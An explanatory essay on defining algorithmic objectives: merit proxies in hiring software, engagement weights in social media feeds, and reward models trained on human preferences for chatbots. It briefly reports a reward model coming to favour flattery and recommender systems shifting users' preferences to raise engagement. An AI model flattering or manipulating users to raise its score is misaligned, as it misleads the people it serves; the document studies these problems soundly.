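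Employers often call what they want "merit". Like health need, merit is a construct, but it depends more on somebody's purposes. A blood test shows how severe a patient's diabetes is, whatever the hospital plans to do about it. But whether a quick, curt nurse is better than a slow, kind one depends on what the ward wants from its nurses. The hospital can't find the answer in its staff records, because it has to decide what it values before it knows which records matter.

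### Five common targets

Suppose a chain of furniture shops wants software to shortlist its sales staff. It could train a model on any of these targets.

| Target | Why an employer might choose it | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Length of stay | Replacing staff is expensive | Commuting distance, child care, better offers elsewhere |
| Sales | They bring in money | Which shifts and departments the manager assigns |
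| Managers' ratings | Managers notice things that tills don't record | Managers' favourites and prejudices |
| Test scores | Everyone takes the same test | Schooling and practice |
| Resemblance to chosen employees | Nobody has to put merit into words | Whom the company hired and kept in the past |

A salesperson who outsells everyone else but leaves after 18 months for a better job is an excellent employee judged by sales and a poor one judged by length of stay. Passi and Barocas describe an employer who wants personable sales staff, finds this hard to define, and settles for sales figures because they are easier to monitor. But a pushy salesperson can sell a lot to customers who never come back. In *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023), Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues mention two alternatives: how well applicants will work with others, and whether customers will enjoy dealing with them.

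A manager's rating can take such things into account, but it can also be unfair. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) told the American employment regulator that a model will treat biased ratings as accurate. If managers rate disabled employees below colleagues who perform equally well, the model will too. Even fair ratings can mislead, because people may perform worse in a hostile workplace.

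Tests avoid the prejudices of individual managers. However, Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, describe a growing consensus that tests predict job performance to some extent but often disadvantage minority candidates who would do the job about as well as white ones. They also searched the websites of 18 companies that sold algorithmic assessments, and only five gave any information about validation, the evidence that a score predicts job performance.

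The furniture chain also has data on sales, ratings and length of stay only for the people it hired, so it can't tell how the applicants it rejected would have done.

### How a reasonable target can produce unequal results

Barocas and Selbst argue that reasonable people will disagree about what makes an employee good, and that each definition can affect some groups more than others. Suppose a company counts employees as good if they are rarely late. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* explains how this could harm people with an immigrant background. If they are poorer on average and live further from work, traffic jams and cancelled trains will delay them more often. A model that uses this definition will give them lower scores, even if they do the rest of the job better than their colleagues.

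Length of stay raises the same difficulty. Evolv, which made software to predict who would leave a job, found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. It left distance out of its model because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, though other companies used it. Barocas and Selbst describe such models as "too good", because their predictions are accurate and the results are unequal only because the trait they predict is unevenly distributed.

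Passi and Barocas add two other causes. A company's records may measure the target less accurately for one group, as when ratings are biased. The target may also be harder to predict for one group from the available data, so the model makes more mistakes about that group.

As a rule of thumb for spotting unequal results, American regulators divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. A ratio below four fifths can prompt an investigation. A hypothetical example shows how a change of target can easily push the ratio below four fifths. Half of the applicants are in group A and half are in group B, and the company selects the top 15%. Both groups reason equally well on average, but group B's average speed is half a standard deviation lower. Within each group, speed and reasoning are unrelated.

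| Definition of a good employee | Selected from group A | Selected from group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Reasoning and speed, equally weighted | 19.1% | 10.9% |
| Speed only | 20.6% | 9.4% |

With equal weights, group B's selection rate is 57% of group A's. The groups overlap substantially in speed, but a modest difference in average speed leads to a large difference in the share of each group that reaches the top 15%. The choice of target therefore matters more when selection is strict.

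Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that the choice of target could affect who was selected considerably more than the choice among almost equally accurate models of one target. They used the care-management data of Obermeyer and colleagues, where using cost as the target had put Black patients at a disadvantage. A company that compares ten models that predict sales, but never considers another target, may overlook the more important decision.

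### A simulator for trying out definitions

Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues (2024) built *FairTargetSim*, a free program that lets people define a good employee in two ways and compare the results. It uses real people's scores on eleven online cognitive tests, which the researchers grouped into five abilities: memory, information-processing speed, reasoning, attention and behavioural restraint.

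The user moves five sliders to set how much each ability matters. The program works out a weighted average for each person and draws 100 people at random from the top 15%. It labels these 100 as good employees and everyone else as not good. It then trains a model to find people with test results similar to those of the 100, giving the higher scorers more influence on the training. The user does this twice, perhaps favouring memory the first time and speed the second, and gets two models to compare.

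*Fairness-Aware Interactive Target Variable Definition* (2025), a later paper by the same team, calls the differences "stark". Two definitions often select quite different proportions of men and women, or of people of different ages, nationalities and education levels. The models' error rates for these groups can also differ, and individual applicants move up or down the ranking. In one example, the median score of American candidates was about 0.57 under one definition and 0.63 under the other.

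The simulator shows that the choice of weights can matter, but not which weights are better. It calculates the "good employee" label from the same kind of test scores that the model then uses to predict it. A model could therefore be very accurate without identifying anyone who would do a real job well. Some of the difference between two models may be due to chance, because the program draws its 100 people at random. The data don't include race, and people who take cognitive tests online may differ from the applicants for any particular job.

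Real employers usually name some current employees as good and let the software work out what those people have in common, rather than setting sliders. The researchers suggest that employers could instead combine several managers' judgements, or measures such as sales and years to promotion, and see how different weights change the outcome. They have not yet studied whether using the simulator changes how managers or developers choose a target.

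### Copying past decisions

In 2014 Amazon set up a team to find the best applicants automatically. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) describes the project, based on interviews with five people familiar with it. The team built 500 models for different jobs and locations, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. The models gave each applicant between one and five stars.

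Amazon trained the models on CVs it had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 the company had noticed that the ratings for technical jobs were not neutral between men and women. The models marked down CVs that contained "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to common skills such as programming languages, but favoured verbs like "executed" and "captured", which appeared more often on male engineers' CVs.

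Amazon stopped the terms it had found from affecting the models, but could not be sure the models wouldn't sort candidates unfairly in some other way. The models also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. It told Dastin that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

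Barocas and Selbst described almost exactly this fault three years before Dastin's article. They warned that if an employer had consistently rejected people with degrees from women's colleges, a model trained on those decisions could do the same. In the 1980s, a British medical school used old admissions files to develop a program for sorting applications. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, as the earlier selectors apparently had.

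Both cases involve a faulty proxy more than a disputed goal. Amazon and its critics presumably both wanted good engineers. But past hiring decisions reflect what recruiters thought of applicants, so a model that predicted these decisions perfectly would also reproduce the recruiters' mistakes.

More recent software scores applicants by how closely they resemble current employees. The company pymetrics asked an employer to choose at least 50 people who already did the job. These employees played online games that measured traits such as planning, altruism and willingness to take risks. A model then learned to distinguish their results from those of random people in pymetrics' database, and recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. The employer influenced the model mainly by choosing which employees played the games.

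Goodman argues in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* that if software selects CVs like those in its training data, "reproducing the demographics of the existing workforce is virtually guaranteed". Pymetrics scored applicants using games, which contained no names or mentions of women's clubs, and tried to remove group differences from each model. Bommasani and colleagues examined about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics scored between 2018 and 2022. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is acceptable under the four-fifths rule.

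The results for individual jobs were worse. Among 772 positions with enough data, 10.6% had a statistically significant ratio below four fifths for Black applicants. About a quarter of all applications from Black people went to these positions. The company's corrections may have reduced the differences, but they did not remove them. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the games predict performance, so we can't tell from their study whether these employers were rejecting people who would have done the job well.

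### Checking whether a model predicts the wrong thing

An employer could test whether a model meant to predict merit is better at predicting sex or race. This checks the model's discriminant validity, the requirement that a measure should not capture something else. In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Amanda Coston, a statistician at Berkeley, sets out a procedure that works as follows when there are several acceptable stand-ins for the goal.

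1. The analyst chooses the acceptable stand-ins and one outcome that the model should not predict, such as race.
2. Using a separate group of people, the analyst converts the model's score into a probability for each of these outcomes.
3. For each person in the test group, the analyst measures the error for every outcome and ranks the outcomes from best to worst predicted.
4. The analyst averages the ranks of the forbidden outcome and shuffles the errors within each person many times to see what average chance would produce.

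If the model gave a 60% probability to something that happened, the error is −ln(0.60), or 0.51. At 97%, the error is 0.03. The model passes if the forbidden outcome ranks significantly worse than chance would explain. A failure is inconclusive because the sample may have been too small.

Coston tried the test on records of American law students. The model used undergraduate grades and admission-test scores to predict whether a student's first-year marks would be above the median. The acceptable stand-ins for success were first-year marks, final marks and passing the bar exam. The table gives the model's AUC for each outcome (0.5 is no better than chance).

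| Outcome | AUC |
|---|---|
| First-year marks | 0.63 |
| Final marks | 0.65 |
| Passing the bar exam | 0.76 |
| Race (white or not) | 0.89 |
| Gender | 0.50 |

The model passed the test for gender but failed it for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of students. Coston also trained a model to hide race, but that model failed too.

The 91% is less striking because 93% of the students were white. A score with no information about race would still give every student a 93% chance of being white, so its error would be small for most of them. Its predictions about whether first-year marks were above the median would be much less certain, because half the students are above the median by definition. Coston converts the scores separately for each outcome to make the errors comparable, but an outcome that is nearly always the same is still easier to predict.

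The AUC does not depend on how common an outcome is, so it is better evidence that the first model's scores contained a lot of information about race. The failure of the model trained to hide race is harder to interpret, because its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with race, compared with 0.14 to 0.21 for the three measures of success.

An employer who used the test would also have to choose acceptable stand-ins for merit, and a poor choice could let a bad model pass. If Amazon had used its past hiring decisions, for example, its models might have passed by predicting those decisions better than they predicted sex. Although the test can reveal that a model predicts the wrong thing, it can't show that the stand-ins represent merit.

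### Can a company define merit as it likes?

Employers can reply that they pay the wages, so merit is whatever they need from their staff. On this view, a furniture chain that prefers high sales to charm has made a business decision that outsiders have no standing to correct.

Merit depends on the purpose of a job, and the employer is usually the obvious person to set that purpose. A hospital that needs interpreters who speak Portuguese can select for fluent Portuguese even if some groups do much better than others. Under American law, an employer that selects groups at unequal rates can defend its procedure by showing that it is valid and necessary for the business. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* argues that validity should depend on the essential functions of the job, which the employer should identify through a proper analysis. An employer that has done this analysis and states its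 aim openly has a good answer to the complaint that another company would have chosen differently.

The answer is weaker if another target would have served the same aim. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that an equally effective procedure with less unequal results is evidence that the employer could have avoided the harm. Applicants don't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) argues that this gives developers a reason to test and adjust their systems. If two models predict sales equally well, the furniture chain's preference for sales doesn't justify using the one that excludes more Black applicants. Passi and Barocas also mention that employers might unlawfully choose a neutral-looking target to disguise selection by race or sex.

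An employer may decide what it values in an employee, but that does not justify presenting a convenient record as merit. Reinsch and Goltz describe a large financial company that traditionally hired people with good grades from the best schools. A statistical analysis found that neither the school nor the grades predicted sales. The company was free to value sales, but whether a degree predicts them is a question of fact, and the company had been wrong. Barocas and Selbst suggest that employers keep relying on such credentials because they cost the employer nothing to obtain.

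An audit can miss this mistake if it uses the employer's definition of merit. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes changing an applicant's race, sex and closely related details to those of a privileged group, while keeping skills, experience and credentials the same. The audit flags any rejection that then becomes an acceptance. This would catch a system that marks down the word "women's", if the auditor treats the word as a sign of sex. But the method counts credentials as merit, so it would not flag the financial company's preference for the best schools.

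## Ranking posts by predicted engagement

A social media company sees within seconds how a user responds to a post, whereas an employer may wait a year to find out whether a new salesperson was a good choice. Companies such as Meta and X record these responses, known as engagement, and use them to decide which posts each person sees first. Engagement includes likes, replies, clicks and viewing time. People disagree about whether it shows what users want, and about whether a feed should simply give users what they want.

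### How a feed scores posts

The ranking program first predicts how likely a particular user is to take each of several actions on a post. It then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = sum of (weight × probability)

Suppose two posts are waiting when Priya opens an app. Post A is a friend's holiday photo, which she has a 10% chance of liking and a 1% chance of replying to. Post B is a stranger's complaint about cyclists, which she has a 4% chance of liking and a 5% chance of replying to. If a like and a reply count equally, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.09, so Priya sees the photo first. If a reply counts five times as much as a like, A scores 0.15 and B scores 0.29, so she sees the complaint first. B leads whenever a reply is worth more than 1.5 likes, but data on Priya cannot show how many likes a reply should be worth.

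Twitter published part of its ranking formula in 2023, before it became X that July. A like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets, according to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*. If the post's author answered the reply, it was worth 75 retweets. Platforms change these numbers often, and Twitter had already updated its file once when the Knight First Amendment Institute published *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*.

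In August 2026 X released much more of its code, including its current weights, which Antipov (2026) lists in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Russian for "Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like").

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting or sending the post in a private message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
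| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Pressing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

A reply is now worth five reposts instead of 27, although the figures aren't strictly comparable because X has also changed the model that makes the predictions. With the new weights, Priya's holiday photo scores 0.10 and the complaint about cyclists scores 0.27. But a 0.4% chance that she will press "not interested" lowers the complaint's score by 0.17 and puts the photo back in first place.

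Each weight multiplies the probability that this viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. X added a note to the code to clarify this after many people concluded from the release that one report cancels out 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). On average, a report is less than a thousandth as likely as a like, so the possibility of a report lowers a post's score by less than half as much as the possibility of a like raises it. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* suggests a second reason for giving some actions large weights, which is that they take more effort. Copying a link and sending it to somebody takes longer than tapping a heart, and may be better evidence of interest.

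After computing the weighted sum, X lowers the scores of further posts by the same author, multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, and rearranges the list so that neighbouring posts are less alike. Another program helps authors with small audiences. These steps give up some predicted engagement to add variety and help newcomers, and somebody at X had to decide how much to give up. X's head of product, Keith Coleman, told TechCrunch that the company would consider code changes from the public, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

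### Facebook's points for anger

Facebook changed its ranking in 2018 to promote "meaningful social interactions", especially with friends and family, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. The television station KEYT reported some of the weights from an internal note for the first half of that year. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text 5, and a reply to an event invitation 15.

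Part of the evidence for this scale came from experiments in which Facebook gave some posts slightly more likes or comments than usual. The company used the results to predict how many more posts people would write after getting each kind of feedback. But an angry argument can keep people posting just as a friendly conversation can, so Facebook couldn't tell from the experiments which interactions were meaningful.

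Facebook had counted each emoji reaction ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry") as five likes since 2017, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*. The company reasoned that someone who picks an emoji has taken an extra step, so the post has probably made a stronger emotional impression (Nieman Lab, 2021). This is plausible, but the impression may be a bad one. By November 2019 an internal study had found that "angry", "haha" and "wow" seemed more frequent on low-quality news and misinformation than on other political and health posts, according to the Brazilian outlet Canal Meio. In September 2020 Facebook cut the weight of "angry" to zero. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active on the site as before.

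Publishers and politicians had meanwhile adapted to the formula. Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'* describes an internal report from 2019 in which political parties in the EU, Taiwan and India told Facebook that the change had forced them to be more negative. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in 2018 that dubious science, gross pictures and disturbing news spread best, and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. Such adaptation is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. The parties had a motive to blame Facebook for their own tactics. Facebook defended the change by pointing out that partisan divisions have a long history, but that doesn't explain why a publisher's worst articles began to do better after the formula changed.

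### Do actions show what people want?

Platforms that rank by engagement rely on revealed preference. Nobody made Priya reply to the complaint about cyclists, so her reply is some evidence that she wanted to see it. If what people want is good for them, as desire-based accounts of a good life hold, a feed with more engagement is better for its users. Companies that train chatbots on people's ratings make a similar inference.

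Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, question whether people's actions show what they want. They describe a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The guest may want the host to refill the bowl or to move it somewhere else, and the host can't tell which from the nearly empty bowl.

Their model gives each user two selves. The impulsive self responds only to the post on the screen, and if the post appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay. The considered self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, knowing that the impulsive self may keep the user there too long. The model has four quantities:

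- v is the average value of a post to the considered self while its interest lasts.
- W is the value of what the user could be doing instead.
- q is the chance, after each post, that the considered self is still interested.
- p is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. The considered self is interested for an average of 1/(1 − q) posts and gains v − W from each. The impulsive self then keeps the user scrolling for another p/(1 − p) posts on average, each of which costs W in lost time. The totals are therefore

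posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose that v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8. The table shows what happens as the platform chooses more moreish posts.

| Moreishness (p) | Posts viewed per visit | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 10 | 0 |

As moreishness, p, rises, visits get longer and the platform appears to be doing well. But once p is high enough to make the user's benefit negative, the user stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, engagement is always highest at the point where the user's benefit is zero. They suggest that this is why some very active users suddenly delete their accounts.

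Suppose instead that the platform finds posts that hold the considered self's interest for longer, so that q rises to 0.9 while p stays at 0. The user again views ten posts per visit, but the benefit is 10 instead of 0. The platform can't distinguish the two cases by visit length.

Moreish posts may also be more enjoyable. If v rises by 0.8 as p goes from 0 to 1, the user benefits most at p = 0.5, where they view six posts. Engagement is greatest at a p of about 0.9, where the user views between 13 and 14 posts and gains nothing. Engagement is therefore a good guide to the user's benefit only until that benefit peaks, and the platform would need other data, such as survey answers, to find the peak.

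The platform in this model fails its users even though it is trying to help them, so greed doesn't explain the failure. But the model treats the considered self's wishes as the person's real ones, which is a judgement about what makes a life go well. Someone who meant to read about tax reform but watched dog videos for 20 minutes has not necessarily wasted the time. Kleinberg and colleagues do cite experiments that give the considered self some support. People who gave up social media did not seem less happy, and some seemed happier.

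### Asking Twitter users about their own feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter showed people with what they said they wanted. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the two sets shuffled together and answered questions about every tweet.

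Tweets in the engagement-based feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations. If anger scores followed a bell curve, the average tweet in the engagement-based feed would express more anger than about 68% of those in the chronological one. Among political tweets, the difference was 0.75 standard deviations. Tweets in the engagement-based feed were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. They left readers feeling worse about that side (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08).

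The researchers expected the algorithm to make people happier, because platforms test their rankings partly by whether users come back. Users did feel a little happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

Participants also said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Overall they preferred the algorithm's choices, but by only 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed, yet participants wanted its political tweets less than the chronological ones.

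Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of about 20, that the person most wanted to see. It contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-based feed. But nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and nearly all of the fall in hostility from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents were about as common in both feeds. Readers' feelings about either side did not differ significantly between the two.

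Someone who thinks a feed should respect users' considered wishes would probably accept this trade-off, but someone who thinks it should help citizens understand their opponents would not. Better measurement would not settle this dispute. The researchers also tried a compromise that ranked hostile tweets below others the reader had rated equally. It greatly reduced hostility towards opponents without showing people more from their own side. The researchers had only about 20 tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to include, whereas a platform could draw on millions.

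The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also rated every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past many. The study covers one moment, so it does not show how authors and users adapt to a ranking over the years.

A later study of X, described in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), had similar results. Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and compared the posts in their ranked feeds with those from accounts they followed. The algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. People tended to engage more with posts they disagreed with, and the formula counted angry replies as a sign of interest. The team built a browser extension that ranks posts by the user's values, but Epstein warns that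 such feeds could merely reflect people's tastes.

### Changing the ranking in real feeds

These two studies examined existing feeds, so they can't show what would happen if people used a different one. Piccardi and colleagues tested this in an experiment that *Science* published in November 2025. They recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 American presidential campaign and used a browser extension to reorder their feeds for ten days, without help from X. A language model picked out posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. Some participants saw fewer of these posts near the top of their feeds and others saw more, while control groups kept their usual ranking.

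People who saw fewer of the hostile posts felt warmer towards the other party by about two points on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. The researchers estimate that feelings between American parties normally take about three years to change that much. Two points is a small change for any one person, and ten days is too short to show whether it lasts. But because the experiment assigned feeds at random, it provides better evidence than the audits do that the order of posts affects how people feel about their political opponents.

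In an earlier experiment, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds during the 2020 election campaign and found no significant change in hostility between parties. The two results are compatible because a chronological feed drops the engagement formula but still includes every hostile post that the user's contacts write, whereas Piccardi's team specifically moved hostile posts. Reducing hostility in a feed may therefore require targeting it directly.

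### The platforms' case

Platforms can reasonably defend engagement ranking by pointing to retention, meaning that people keep coming back. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) reports that experiments consistently find substantially higher long-run retention with engagement-ranked feeds than with chronological ones. Retention is better evidence of benefit to the user than a long visit is. In the model of the two selves, the considered self decides whether to open the app, so a user who returns every day has presumably judged it worthwhile. But returning shows only that the benefit is above zero. In the example, a user would return both at p = 0 and at p = 0.8, even though four fifths of the benefit is gone at p = 0.8. People may also return because their friends are there or because an employer expects it.

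Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told Australian journalists in September 2026 that engagement can fall by as much as 50% when people switch to a chronological feed, and that satisfaction drops sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). Companies, brands and publishers post more often than friends do, so their posts crowd out everything else in a chronological feed.

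Constantin replies that Australian legislators want people to spend less time on Instagram, and that professional accounts post so much partly because the ranked feed rewarded them for it. The first point addresses Mosseri's figure for engagement but not his figure for satisfaction, which reflects what users say as well as what they do. Milli and colleagues found a preference in the same direction on Twitter, but it was tiny and did not extend to politics. Constantin may be right about why professional accounts came to post so much, but a user who switches away from the ranked feed tomorrow will still see posts from brands.

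A chronological feed isn't neutral either. It ranks posts only by how recent they are, so someone who posts ten times a day gets ten times the space of someone who posts once. Satisfaction might recover as people unfollowed the accounts that post most, which they had less reason to do while an algorithm was hiding most of the posts. Even if Mosseri is right that people prefer the ranked feed to a chronological one, they might like a feed with different weights better than either.

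### Switching the ranking off, or arguing with it

In September 2026 Australia was consulting on a Digital Duty of Care bill that would make platforms prompt users to turn ranking off. The European Union already requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that doesn't use a personal profile (Trattner, 2026, *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*). The prompt matters because many people never open the settings. But the switch only lets users choose between the company's objective and chronological order, so they can't use it to ask for fewer arguments and more posts about gardening.

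On 13 October 2026, Meta introduced controls that let Facebook users describe in their own words what they want to see. A language model interprets the request, and the recommendations can change within the same session. Instagram and TikTok have controls for individual topics, though TikTok says its controls don't remove a topic entirely. These tools let people express considered wishes that likes and viewing time can't convey. As Trattner points out, a person may watch a video to the end out of enjoyment, out of fear, or to check whether it is true, and the viewing time is the same in each case.

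Meta combines these requests with the signals it already uses, so someone still has to choose how much weight the requests get. Suppose Priya asks for fewer disaster videos. Based on her past behaviour, a disaster video scores 0.30 and a gardening video 0.20. If her request lowers the disaster video's score by 0.05, that video still ranks first, but a reduction of 0.15 would put the gardening video ahead. If she then watches a report about a flood in her own town, the disaster video's score starts to rise again.

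Trattner argues that a request of this kind should have a definite scope and duration. If Priya asks for a month without disaster videos, reading one article about a flood should not end the month early. This seems right for explicit requests, because otherwise the user's behaviour can overrule them without her knowing. It is less clear for vague requests, because a program that took "fewer disaster videos" too literally might hide a flood warning, and topics overlap so much that it would make mistakes in any case. Trattner responds that the app should show how it has interpreted a request and let the user correct it, while softer wishes such as "show less" can stay adaptable.

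### Raising the score by changing the user

A system can raise its score by changing Priya's tastes as well as by guessing them. Suppose she engages with 30% of the gardening videos she sees and 20% of the videos about celebrity feuds. Suppose also that her rate for feud videos would rise steadily as she saw more of them, reaching 60% after 100 videos.

A program that maximises the chance of a reaction to the next post will always show Priya gardening posts, and she will react to about 300 of 1,000. A program that maximises total reactions over all 1,000 posts will show her feuds, which get about 40 reactions from the first 100 videos and 540 from the other 900, or 580 in total. The company could turn Priya into a follower of celebrity feuds without planning to, by setting the program to maximise long-run engagement, as critics of clickbait often ask. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues showed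 that recommendation systems trained on long-run engagement can shift the preferences of simulated users in this way.

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned American X users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more active, and their views on several political issues moved to the right. Those who moved the other way did not show the opposite changes, probably because the ranked feed had led them to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed. If so, a chronological feed partly reflects what an algorithm showed the user earlier, and opting out does not restore the user's earlier tastes or contacts. Milli and colleagues make the same point about the feeds they used for comparison.

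Other evidence suggests that fears of algorithms fundamentally changing people are often exaggerated. Milli and colleagues cite several studies that found no lasting effect of ranking on beliefs. They also cite research on YouTube, which found that many people who watched extreme channels had subscribed to them or followed links from other websites, although critics had accused YouTube of leading viewers to extreme videos step by step. Getting people to follow new accounts is also a much smaller effect than changing what they value.

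It is hard to find a standard for judging a change in someone's tastes. After a year of feuds, Priya may sincerely prefer them to gardening, and on a desire-based account of a good life she then has little ground for complaint. Education also changes what people want, and few people object when a teacher gets a class to enjoy poetry. But pupils and parents know what the teacher is trying to do, and the teacher is trying to benefit the class. The program would push Priya towards anything that raised her reaction rate, whether poetry or feuds. A platform could ask users beforehand which tastes they would like to develop, but this gives the earlier self authority over the later one, and people are sometimes glad of changes they would have refused.

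### When people adopt the metric as their own aim

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a related process called value capture. A person whose values are rich and hard to put into words enters a setting that offers a simple version of them, usually a number, and begins to act on that version instead. Nguyen's examples include people who start exercising for their health and end up trying to raise their step count, and people who join Twitter to discuss ideas and end up pursuing likes and retweets.

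Suppose a physics teacher named Tomas joins X to help people understand science. His careful thread on entropy gets 12 likes, and his joke about flat-earthers gets 4,000. If he writes more jokes because they bring readers to the threads, he is still treating likes as only a means. If he comes to think the joke was the better piece of work because it got more likes, that is value capture. Unlike preference change, which affects what people want to see, value capture here affects what they want to make. It happens because Tomas can see how many likes each post gets.

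Value capture differs from Goodhart's law, where somebody still holds the original goal and can notice that the measure misses it. After value capture, the person no longer minds that the measure misses the goal. The BuzzFeed staff who felt pressure to make bad content had not undergone value capture, because they still thought the content was bad.

Simple measures also have advantages. A step counter gets some people out of the house, and a writer who ignores all feedback may never learn that readers are bored. Nguyen, who has also written a book in praise of games, accepts that people can enjoy pursuing a score and benefit from it. But a chess player stops caring about checkmate when the game ends, whereas Tomas cares about his likes throughout the day, and they concern something that mattered to him before he had an account. Nguyen's main objection is that people adopt values that an institution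 designed for its own purposes and for millions of people, instead of working out values that suit their own lives.

X's published weights could add to the problem, because people can now aim at the formula as well as the visible counts. Within days of the release, *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) passed on advice from Business Insider about what to post, starting with the fact that a copied link is worth 40 likes. Since 2021, Instagram has let users hide like counts on posts. This may help someone like Tomas forget about the count, but the likes still affect who sees the next post.

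## Training chatbots on human approval

Social media companies can write their ranking formulas as a list of weights, but nobody has managed to do this for a chatbot's answers. A good answer about tax law has little in common with a good answer to someone whose marriage is failing. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, therefore ask people which answers they prefer and train a model to predict those preferences. The predictions become part of the chatbot's objective function.

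### From comparisons to a score

Suppose Rosa tells a chatbot that she skipped her sister's wedding after a quarrel, and asks whether she was right. Answer A tells her she was right to protect herself. Answer B sympathises, but adds that her sister was probably hurt and suggests phoning her. The company developing the chatbot shows pairs like this to paid raters, who choose the answer they think is better.

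The company uses these choices to train a reward model, which reads a question and an answer and gives the answer a score, r. The Bradley–Terry formula, a close relative of the one behind chess ratings, connects the scores to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The predicted chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A is one point ahead, it is 73%, and if A is two points ahead, it is 88%. Suppose the reward model puts B one point ahead, but the rater chooses A. The formula gave that choice only a 27% chance, so the training program adjusts the model to raise A's score and lower B's. After many thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no rater has seen.

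The chatbot then writes answers to a large number of questions, the reward model scores them, and a program makes high-scoring answers more likely in future. Companies usually subtract a penalty so that the chatbot doesn't drift into strange text:

objective = average score − β × KL

KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the chatbot's answers have moved from those it gave before this stage of training, and β is the weight of the penalty.

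Developers can also write down more of the objective. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) first list what matters in a task, such as the duration, cost, safety and comfort of a car journey, and use people's comparisons only to set the weight of each item. Anyone can then read the weights and object to them. A reward model contains no such list, so a company may not discover that its model favours flattery until the chatbot starts to flatter people.

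### Whose approval, and when

The score depends on who rates the answers and what instructions they follow. For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another on roughly 73% of comparisons. These contractors had to prioritise helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The ranking of Rosa's two answers could easily reverse from one set of instructions to the other.

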